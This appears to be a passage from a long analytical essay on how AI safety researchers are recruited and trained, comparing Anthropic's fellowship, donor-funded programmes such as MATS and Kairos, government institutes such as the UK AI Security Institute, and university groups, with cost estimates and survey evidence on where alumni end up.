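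A company learns much more about a candidate from a four-month fellowship than from an interview. Anthropic gives up some of that advantage by encouraging fellows to publish, since rivals can read the papers, although a mentor still knows better than any reader which of several co-authors had the ideas. AI researchers also change employers readily, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he now mentors fellows. What a company learns about fellows therefore seems unlikely to explain the spending alone.

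If the company spends $127,000 on each fellow and hires 35% of them, each hire costs roughly $363,000, before counting mentors' time. If the average hire stays for two years and the fellowship research is worth nothing to the company, it breaks even only if each hire's value, minus pay, exceeds that of a recruit from elsewhere by about $181,000 a year. If the research is worth half of what the fellowship costs, that figure falls to about $91,000.

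The research clearly has some value. An early fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic says this became a key component of the protections it uses when releasing its more dangerous models. The cost per hire also looks modest compared with what companies offer established researchers. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes offers to some of them worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

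Anthropic also says it runs the programme because AI safety needs a broader pool of researchers than the company has. To the extent that this is its motive, the company is acting much like a donor, and the programme depends on its leaders continuing to care about that need. If the motive is mostly commercial, the programme should last as long as it is a good way to hire, but it will tend to follow the company's hiring needs. The added tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems fit the commercial explanation better, though the company could have both motives.

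### Whether donors subsidise company recruitment

Many graduates of donor-funded programmes go to companies that could afford to train them. Over 80% of the first cohort of Astra, Constellation's fellowship, now work full-time in AI safety, at employers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics could object that donors are paying for rich companies' recruitment.

In Becker's model, the complaint would be mistaken about who benefits, because graduates with general skills would receive the full value of their training in higher pay. The more Acemoglu and Pischke's model applies, the more of that value goes to the employer. A donor who wants more safety research may accept either outcome, provided that the money leads to research that would not have happened otherwise.

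The more serious form of the complaint is that the company would have paid for the training itself. The earlier formula for a donor's contribution applies here. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance a company would have trained the fellows it later hires, and a 10% chance that anyone would have trained those who go to nonprofits and government institutes. If the money a company saves does nothing for safety, the donor's money achieves 20% of its apparent value for fellows who join companies and 90% for the others. The overall figure is 55% if the two groups of fellows are equal in size and in value per fellow.

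The 80% is a guess, and probably too high for many fellows. Larkin reports an estimate that Anthropic rejects about 98% of applicants, and someone it wants to hire after a MATS fellowship may not have appealed to it before. In that case, the donor paid for training that the company was not willing to provide. To improve the estimate of 80%, MATS and Astra could ask the fellows whom companies hire whether they had already applied to a company programme, and with what result.

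A programme could also charge companies for each graduate they hire, as recruitment agencies do. This would recover some of the subsidy but would give the programme a financial reason to steer people towards companies rather than METR or a government institute. Charging for services instead avoids that problem. Constellation already screens applicants and provides desks for company fellowships, and donors subsidise this work only if the companies pay less than the services cost.

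### Which functions companies now perform

Companies have gone further in paying people while they learn than in any of the other four functions of field-building. A technically strong applicant whom Anthropic wants no longer needs a donor's stipend, which is usually much smaller than what Anthropic pays. Companies have supported a few hundred people at most in this way so far, and donors still pay for most of those the companies turn down.

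Companies and independent organisations share the work of training safety researchers. Company researchers mentor fellows at MATS as well as their own, and Constellation supports Anthropic's safety and security fellows in Berkeley. Mentors' time is limited, so company fellowships could draw them away from independent programmes. A senior researcher who supervises two fellows at Anthropic may have no time for a third at MATS, and a donor cannot easily find a replacement with the same experience.

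Companies now also do some of the recruiting. In September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering school advertised Anthropic's fellowship to students about to graduate (USC Viterbi, 2026). It told them they needed strong Python programming but no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. A student can now apply to do safety research without having met anyone from a safety group. But a careers notice reaches people who are already looking for a job, so it would not have reached Hobbhahn in his first week at university.

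Anthropic's fellowship also excludes people who do not already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because it does not sponsor visas. MATS sponsors American exchange visas where necessary, and ARENA pays visa expenses for its London bootcamp. A talented programmer in Lagos or São Paulo without such a right to work therefore has a much lower p0 than a similar programmer in San Francisco, and a donor's money is likely to make more difference to the programmer with the lower p0.

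Each company chooses, at least in outline, what its own fellows study. Anthropic's mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. The independent programmes offer projects that reflect the interests of a wider range of employers, though many of their mentors come from the same companies.

Companies have left the founding of organisations almost entirely to others. The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships prepare people for research, and neither offers a track for founders, though Anthropic says it has helped many fellows get safety jobs elsewhere. The MATS Residency does include an incubation track, which can lead to raising money and launching a new organisation.

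## Government institutes and university groups

In 2023 the British government founded a new organisation for safety researchers, something AI companies have left almost entirely to others. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The United States, the European Union and Canada set up their own bodies within about a year. Universities had safety groups earlier, and most people in the field learned their mathematics or machine learning at a university.

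A donor might hope to hand work over to government institutes and university groups, since they have no AI products to sell and a state can pay for longer than most foundations. How much they have taken over depends on whether they bring in new people or hire those donors have already trained and, for the university groups, on where their money comes from.

### The UK institute as an employer

The AI Security Institute hired 23 researchers in the four months to February 2024 and had more than 30 by May. By October 2026 it had over 100 technical staff. That is twice the 50 in McAleese's count a year earlier, though part of the difference is probably due to how staff were counted, because the institute also employs engineers who build and protect its testing systems. Its budget is £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another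 £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

Normal civil service salaries would make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want, so the AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance. Its July 2026 advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, lists a base salary of £39,850 at the lowest grade, plus an allowance of £25,150 to £35,150. At the highest grade the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the £145,000 total. The same summer, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a fixed-term research engineer in its defence programme, which is more than the AI Security Institute would pay its junior engineers without the allowance.

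It still cannot match the companies' pay. At $1.30 to the pound, its top salary is about $190,000 before pension contributions, slightly less than the yearly rate Anthropic pays its fellows.

The AI Security Institute mostly hires people who are already trained. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes the institute as his first government job. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute says the rest of its technical staff have experience in companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories.

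Irving was working on AI safety before he joined, so hiring him did not add a researcher to the field. His move did leave a vacancy at DeepMind, which may eventually have benefited someone newer to the field. The move had a larger effect on what he worked on, because a company's alignment team and a government institute need different things from a senior researcher.

The institute does some training on the job. Applicants for the security post did not have to be career security specialists. The institute promised them mentoring and a learning budget, and expected them to learn more about security. But they already had to be able to write production-quality code quickly. Taking such a post is the kind of mid-career move that Anthropic's first fellowship cohort was meant to help with, and the post offers little to a student who has just finished a first machine learning course.

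The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and, unlike Anthropic's fellowship, sponsors visas. Security vetting rules out some applicants, though not every post requires it. The institute warns that the common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level ten or more. Skilled programmers who have never lived in the UK could compete for some of its jobs, but probably not for the security post, for which applicants should normally have lived there for five years.

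The institute therefore mainly complements donor-funded programmes. It raises p0 much more for experienced engineers than for beginners. Its growth has also lowered displacement by creating jobs for fellowship and bootcamp graduates.

### The Alignment Project

The institute reaches more newcomers to AI safety through its grants than through its own jobs. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, pays researchers elsewhere to work on keeping AI systems under human control. The UK government announced the scheme on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with more than £15 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added since launch.

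The coalition behind it includes almost every kind of funder in the field. British, Canadian and Australian public bodies contribute, as do Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The philanthropic members include Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Private investors can also put venture capital into companies that try to sell alignment methods, so the scheme can help found organisations as well as support research.

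Grants in the first round ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, with additional terms for companies. According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, the timetable was as follows:

1. Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send an outline of the project.
2. The institute planned to choose a shortlist within a week.
3. Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor from the institute.
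4. The institute aimed to decide three to five weeks after that.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute's staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The winning projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If all the money went to these projects, they received an average of about £450,000 each.

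The Alignment Project's design is close to that of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, but it is roughly five times as large, more selective and run by a state body. As in 2015, the winners were mostly established researchers. They include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. They are working on how to balance an AI system's capability against its safety, and on what a system that can deliberately forget should remember. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict and steer what kind of model they get.

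Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded with philanthropic money. LawZero is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which is awkward even though the field is small and its best-known experts are often applicants too.

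The institute told applicants that they could be "just beginning to explore" alignment, by which it meant new to the topic, since they still needed an institution and a credible research team. For an economist at Yale, the scheme works almost entirely through the direction effect. It probably also provides some ordinary training, because university grants usually pay for postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and £450,000 could employ two or three of them for a couple of years.

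The Alignment Project funds organisations, so it could not have given Hobbhahn the personal grant he needed in 2022. Payment terms can also be an obstacle. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and makes a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. Unlike a university, two people starting an organisation usually cannot cover their costs while they wait to be paid.

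The institute left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded after its staff had helped to improve them. Funding them all at the average grant size would cost donors about £18 million. Because the state has already turned these proposals down, donors are less likely than usual to pay for work it would have funded anyway. Some were presumably rejected for good reasons, so donors would want to see the reviews.

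### A second round that did not open

When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. It repeated this in March in *Our priority research areas*. By August it was saying in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant schemes. It had not announced a second round by late October, when the Treasury promised the £120 million.

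A cancelled or postponed funding round does the most harm to people who planned around it. A professor who expected to apply in July has to decide in the spring whether to offer a student a place. If the answer comes in August, the student will have gone elsewhere. Philanthropic funders change their minds too, but there are several of them, so an applicant let down by one can try another.

The other schemes have been smaller. The institute opened its Systemic Safety Grants in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 for research on how AI failures could spread through services such as finance, health care and energy. Twenty projects received grants in April 2025, and the scheme then closed. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for academics and nonprofits studying misuse and safeguards, among other subjects. The AI Security Institute asked applicants to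 propose research that would not happen without the money, though applicants have an obvious reason to say this about their projects.

### Washington, Brussels and Ottawa

No other government body combines the UK institute's hiring with grant-making on that scale.

| Body | Money | Whom it hires | Outside research it funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | Experienced researchers and engineers, policy staff | Alignment Project and two smaller schemes |
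| US centre, now called CAISSI | $10 million a year | A small team of testers | Nothing on the scale of the Alignment Project |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Technical specialists, lawyers and officials, nearly all EU citizens | Contracts for technical help with enforcing the AI Act, worth about €9 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Few staff of its own | Canadian academics, through the research organisation CIFAR, and a contribution to the Alignment Project |

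The American budget is remarkably small. Two of Anthropic's later fellowship cohorts probably cost more than the centre receives in a year.

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mandate more focused on national security and American companies' competitiveness. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the parent institute then became acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

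The centre still produced a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July, but by August it had stopped publishing its findings, and members of Congress were asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring it prominence and more money. In either case, the centre is hard to recommend to young researchers who want to publish.

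Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or rename by decree, but it would not stop a president from replacing the director.

The EU AI Office already has that kind of legal basis. The AI Act, which came into force in 2024, makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the office carries out that supervision. Its technical staff read companies' safety documentation, request information and can evaluate models. The office therefore needs people who can do safety research, but it hires them to enforce rules. Many are on fixed-term contracts. The law has still come under political pressure, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's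 rules for high-risk uses. The same proposal would have given the AI Office more powers, which suggests that the office itself was not the target.

Canada's AI safety institute mostly funds research that others do. Justin Trudeau's government launched it in November 2024. Mark Carney's government, which took over the following spring, kept it but put more emphasis on getting Canadian firms to adopt AI. When the institute joined the Alignment Project, the minister responsible, Evan Solomon, mentioned investing in "scale, infrastructure, and adoption" before he mentioned reliability.

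Britain also changed its institute's emphasis. A Conservative government founded the institute, and Labour renamed it seven months after winning the 2024 election, saying it would focus on security and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described Beaumont's appointment as a sign that the focus on national security had grown stronger. But alignment research continued, and the Alignment Project began five months after the renaming.

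None of the four bodies runs a large entry-level programme comparable to MATS or ARENA. They hire people who can already do the work and fund institutions that already employ such people. Within the areas each government cares about, they also choose what these researchers study. Donors, companies and universities still find and train beginners.

### University groups and who pays for them

Universities are much better placed to train beginners. The best-known university safety group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016. The group's central idea is that a machine should not be certain what people want. A machine that has to learn human goals from human behaviour has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has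 misunderstood them.

The centre has helped build the field by finding people, training them and shaping their interests. Among its former doctoral students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell now leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, Rohin Shah went to Google DeepMind's safety team, and Adam Gleave co-founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The centre also takes interns who have not yet started a doctorate.

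Donors paid for much of this. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley about $5.6 million over five years to launch the centre and about $11.4 million in 2021 for another five. The two grants average $1.7 million a year, enough to support about 17 doctoral students if each costs $100,000 a year including tuition and overheads. Russell was a professor at Berkeley long before 2016, and the university would have kept paying him without the grants.

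Most academic safety groups divide the costs in a similar way. The university pays the professor and provides the laboratory, the degree and able students. Outside grants pay for computing and most of the students' and postdoctoral researchers' time. Open Philanthropy also helped David Krueger start a group at Cambridge and made grants to professors at several American universities who worked on making models robust. When a donor pays for a student, the university adds the supervisor's time at no charge, which is leverage in GiveWell's sense.

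It isn't possible to calculate exactly how much of the academic work depends on donors, because departments pool salaries, teaching posts and grants. As a rough estimate, if one in six of the 125 academics in McAleese's count is a professor on the university's payroll, and donors pay for between a third and two thirds of the others, then philanthropy funds about 35 to 70 of the posts that look like university employment. The self-described safety groups in that count are the most likely to depend on safety donors. Professors who study robustness or interpretability under another name rely far more on public and company grants, and would continue their work without safety donors.

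A growing number of academic researchers is weak evidence that universities have replaced philanthropy. In a group like Berkeley's, donors now pay the university that employs a researcher instead of paying the researcher directly.

### Doctoral fellowships

Donors have also supported individual students. From 2018 to 2022, the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship chose about 40 doctoral students in machine learning and gave each a stipend of $40,000 a year for up to five years, plus tuition and $10,000 a year for research expenses. By comparison, the US National Science Foundation now pays its graduate fellows $37,000 a year for three years. Most of the students Open Philanthropy picked were at leading departments and would have found funding elsewhere. Their probability of becoming AI researchers without the fellowship (p0) was close to 1.

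The fellowship's value therefore depended on what the fellows chose to study. A student whose salary comes from an adviser's grant usually has to work on the subject of that grant. A fellow can change subject at no expense to the adviser, and Open Philanthropy also held meetings where fellows could talk to others who took AI risk seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who joined in 2020, later founded the Center for AI Safety, and Ethan Perez, from the same class, leads safety research at Anthropic. Other fellows pursued careers outside AI safety. Noam Brown, from the first class, became a leading developer of OpenAI's reasoning models, and Aidan Gomez, from the second, co-founded the AI company Cohere.

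It is unclear what effect the fellowship had on these careers, since Hendrycks was already working on robustness when he received it and Brown was already famous for building programs that beat professional poker players. But their careers show how widely outcomes can vary when a donor selects for talent and leaves the subject open. Later schemes were narrower. The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships, named after the cryptocurrency developer who paid for them, offer similar money only to doctoral students who intend to work on existential risks from AI.

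Governments also train doctoral students. In 2019 the British government began funding a doctoral centre in "safe and trusted" AI at King's College London and Imperial College London, and it later added one at York on the safety of autonomous systems. These programmes use public money to find and train beginners, but their subject is broader than the concern of most safety donors. The London centre emphasises systems whose reasoning people can check with logic, and York's grew out of safety engineering for machines such as vehicles and medical devices. Graduates could move into work on frontier models, but a donor would need to know what share do so without further help.

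### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

In 2023 the National Science Foundation and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, launched a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It was the clearest American attempt to make safety an ordinary subject of public research. The funders asked researchers for evidence that a whole system would stay safe in use, including in conditions its designers had not foreseen. The first grants, made that autumn, totalled $10.9 million.

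The National Science Foundation offered donors more than money. Its name and peer review made AI safety respectable in departments that might have been wary of a grant from an unfamiliar philanthropist, and a young academic can put one of its awards in a tenure file without having to explain it. The foundation's announcements also reached professors who had never heard of Open Philanthropy.

But the programme was never made permanent and had only two application deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. Projects of this sort usually last three or four years, so most of its money will have run out by 2028. Professors who moved into the subject because of the programme now have to find other funding or return to their previous subject. In 2025 the Trump administration also cancelled more than a thousand of the foundation's grants in various fields and asked Congress to cut its budget by more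 than half. Congress kept most of the money, but departments that are unsure of next year's grants admit fewer students.

Donors might have hoped that the foundation would take the programme over and run it alone, but it has not done so.

### Posts, degrees and access to ministers

A government institute can offer a place inside the state, which neither a donor nor a university can buy. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before companies release them and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Leung was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. *Reflections on AISI*, which Irving wrote on leaving, describes the institute's research as turning "unusually directly into policy and action". In late November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the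 letter the next day. A MATS fellow with the same finding would first have to get the government's attention.

It can also offer a salaried job with a good pension, though senior staff have not stayed long. Irving had left by November 2026, though he stayed on as an adviser, and Yarin Gal, a former research director, had also left. Leung stepped back from full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A young institute can survive such departures, especially if it is growing, but researchers who joined to work with particular people may find them gone after two years.

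Public bodies must also follow their funders' priorities, which can shift without a change of government. The Alan Turing Institute had worked on subjects such as health and the environment since 2015. In 2025 ministers pressed it to concentrate on defence, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure that September, as Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported. A minister who decided that alignment research was a distraction from cyber security could put similar pressure on the AI Security Institute.

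Universities protect people better once they have tenure. A tenured professor can spend ten years on an unfashionable idea, criticise any company and contradict the government that pays for the laboratory. Universities also award doctorates, which many research employers still value and which help with visas. But universities are slow. An American student who began a doctorate in autumn 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would typically finish in 2026 or 2027, when the models in the original research plan would be obsolete. Few departments can afford to train or run the largest models, which is why the Alignment Project offers computing along with its grants.

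Universities also lose supervisors to the companies. Sam Bowman set up an alignment group at New York University and then went to Anthropic. Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley's centre, went to lead safety work at Google DeepMind. Each may do more for safety at a company, but when a professor leaves, the university loses several doctoral places every few years, and donors can replace a stipend more easily than a supervisor.

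## Evidence on what independent recruitment and training still add

Donors still pay for most of the recruitment and training of beginners. The effect of this work depends on how many of those beginners would have entered the field without it. The largest published body of evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the work.

### What people credited in 2023

Coefficient Giving surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about what had led them to work on global catastrophic risks, of which AI is one. Bergal gives results from the later survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies and of research, policy and field-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. They named the four most important influences on their career path, with no list to choose from. Among the answers were:

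| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and reasoning | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

Many of the university groups belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In all, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

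The most common answers are things people encounter before they choose a career, when companies do little recruiting. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that Harvard's safety group probably made a real difference to him. At one of its retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. He then applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood and stayed. The group, the fellowship and the employer all contributed, and a survey cannot measure how much each one did. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a smaller effect. Brewer came to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner because of friends at Oxford who already did.

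MATS had run only a few cohorts by 2023, and most of its applicants had already decided to try safety research, so the 2% for MATS isn't evidence that the program had little effect.

Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and people answering a funder's questions may think first of what it funds. The survey also left out anyone who had joined a university group and lost interest, so it cannot show what share of a group's members enter the field.

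The survey's age is a bigger problem here. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, before the UK institute or Anthropic's fellowship existed. A student who missed the local safety group in 2021 might never have learned that AI safety work existed, whereas a similar student today would probably hear about AI risk from the news. SPAR, a remote research programme run by the nonprofit Kairos, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said that recent developments, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had prompted their interest. The share who would enter the field anyway (p0) has therefore probably risen, even among people no company has tried to recruit. The survey shows that independent recruitment mattered a great deal in the early 2020s, but not how much it matters now.

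### What became of MATS fellows

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran until the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work (49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently), and one person was working on making AI more capable.

The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, 85 of whom didn't reply. The true share working on alignment was between 36%, if none of those 85 did, and 90%, if all of them did.

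Another survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. This bias looks small for publications. About 39 of the 53 respondents (74%) from the sixth and seventh cohorts and their extensions said they had published since taking part. A separate tracker, described in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, lists publications for 113 of 148 fellows (76%) from the same cohorts. The tracker covers several more months and may count publications differently. There is no similar check on the employment figures.

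By August 2026 MATS had supported more than 630 researchers, who had co-written over 215 papers. MATS now says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety. Earlier in the year it reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025, so adding the 2025 graduates seems to have lowered the share. They have had less time to find work and may face more competition. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that roughly 80% of alumni were still in the field, though he calls this preliminary.

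People can work on AI safety without having a job at a safety organisation. MATS followed up the fellows who had continued into its spring 2024 extension and found that within five months, 61% worked full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were independent researchers, 22% were studying for doctorates, and 17% had not found employment by December 2024. Independent researchers often depend on grants, so donors may have paid for both the training and the work that followed.

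These figures all measure outcomes. How many people MATS adds to the field depends heavily on p0, the share of fellows who would have entered without it. Suppose that 75% of fellows enter the field and a quarter of the additional entrants displace someone else. Every 100 fellows then add about 41 people to the field if p0 is 20%, but only about 11 if it is 60%.

The 2024 survey asked alumni directly about the effects of MATS. Of the alumni surveyed, apparently counting only those with a publication, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who thought it only possible. Alumni could choose more than one answer, and 24% said MATS had brought a publication forward, most of them by six months or less.

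The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, considers this possibly the most important result in the report. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), she argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. That is plausible, but being motivated doesn't get someone a mentor, and the other 70% needed at least some pay.

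Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. He also argued that MATS offers less pay and prestige than a job at a safety organisation, so people who could get such a job would presumably take it instead. If so, most fellows had no better offer when they accepted, but that doesn't show what offers they would have had a year later. Since 2025, those could have included a better-paid fellowship at Anthropic.

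Other programmes publish even less. Thomas-Walters examined 17 of them, including MATS, Astra, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it has not released its findings.

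In 2026, Coefficient Giving nevertheless gave Kairos $50 million for two years of work. Kairos had traced about 80 people from its programmes into full-time safety jobs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case by hand, counting only jobs at organisations they considered focused on the mission. Kairos believes it was responsible for a large fraction of these careers because many of the 80 had dealt with no other safety programme, and surveys before and after its programmes also suggested this. This is better evidence than a placement rate alone, but someone who dealt only with Kairos in 2025 might still have found BlueDot or Anthropic without it.

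### How employers choose whom to hire

Alumni who answered the 2025 survey most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together.

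In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so even well-funded organisations often hire only people who need little help. These organisations have little room for hiring mistakes, and the evidence they trust most is having worked with a candidate or hearing from a known researcher who has. Academic references count for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

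A fellowship gives an employer that evidence because a mentor sees the fellow's work for months. Some employers still found three months too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people. MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter for hiring, and it describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, but its account fits what others have found.

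*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who hire or place staff. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet some posts stayed empty for months. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Most of the interviewees were having trouble entering the field, so the sample probably makes this difficulty look more common than it is.

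Whether a fellow displaces another candidate depends on why the post is empty. If an employer has a post and a supervisor but cannot tell which of 670 applicants to trust, a fellowship that identifies a good one fills a post that would otherwise have stayed vacant. If the employer can supervise only one more person, the fellowship mostly affects which applicant gets the place. Internal headcount limits put some larger organisations that MATS interviewed in a similar position. Having more fellows does little for either kind of employer, and the number of fellows has grown substantially. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

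Personal contacts also help people get into fellowships. When MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, at least one mentor or team ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. Stronger applicants are more likely to have such a referee, so the reference explains only part of the gap. Still, MATS tends to choose people who already know someone in the field, and these people are more likely than others to have entered it without the fellowship.

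### Whether company fellowships provide the same evidence

Anthropic's fellowship is probably a better trial for a job at the company than MATS is. It lasts four months, compared with ten to twelve weeks at MATS, and the people who will make the hiring decision can watch the candidate during that time. However, MATS says about three quarters of its fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, so many have a longer record to show an employer.

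A reference from a well-known Anthropic researcher should also carry weight at METR or the UK institute. But company fellows who look for work elsewhere face a version of the problem Acemoglu and Pischke described, in which outsiders suspect that an employer has kept its best people. Anthropic hires over a third of its fellows, so another organisation may wonder why Anthropic didn't hire the one applying to it. MATS fellows face less of this suspicion, because everyone who finishes the programme has to find work elsewhere. The difference shouldn't be exaggerated, because MATS mentors also hire some of their own fellows, and a good reference can explain that a company fellow preferred to leave.

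MATS also exposes applicants to many more employers, with about 100 mentors per cohort from several companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Companies use it to find people too. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that Anthropic designed a work test that some summer 2026 applicants took.

Neither kind of fellowship helps much with getting company jobs that involve putting safety measures into products. The hiring managers distinguished this work from research. In it, a change that prevents harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't learn to do this outside a frontier company, and companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

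For people who will work at the host company, a company fellowship is about as good an extended trial as MATS. Independent programmes still add more for people who will work elsewhere, especially at small organisations that cannot afford to run their own fellowships.

### Should more safety researchers become field-builders?

Bergal thinks many of the people whom safety organisations only narrowly decide to hire would do more good by founding or helping to set up field-building organisations. She includes hires at Apollo, METR, RAND, the UK institute and Anthropic's safety teams. She admits she has no rigorous method for comparing the two careers.

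The number of applicants for research posts supports her. If someone turns down such a post, the runner-up may be nearly as good, whereas field-building organisations struggle to find experienced people who are familiar with AI safety. Żurek found few programmes that train generalists, who can manage projects, organise events or run an organisation. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the lack of generalists had become the field's biggest talent gap.

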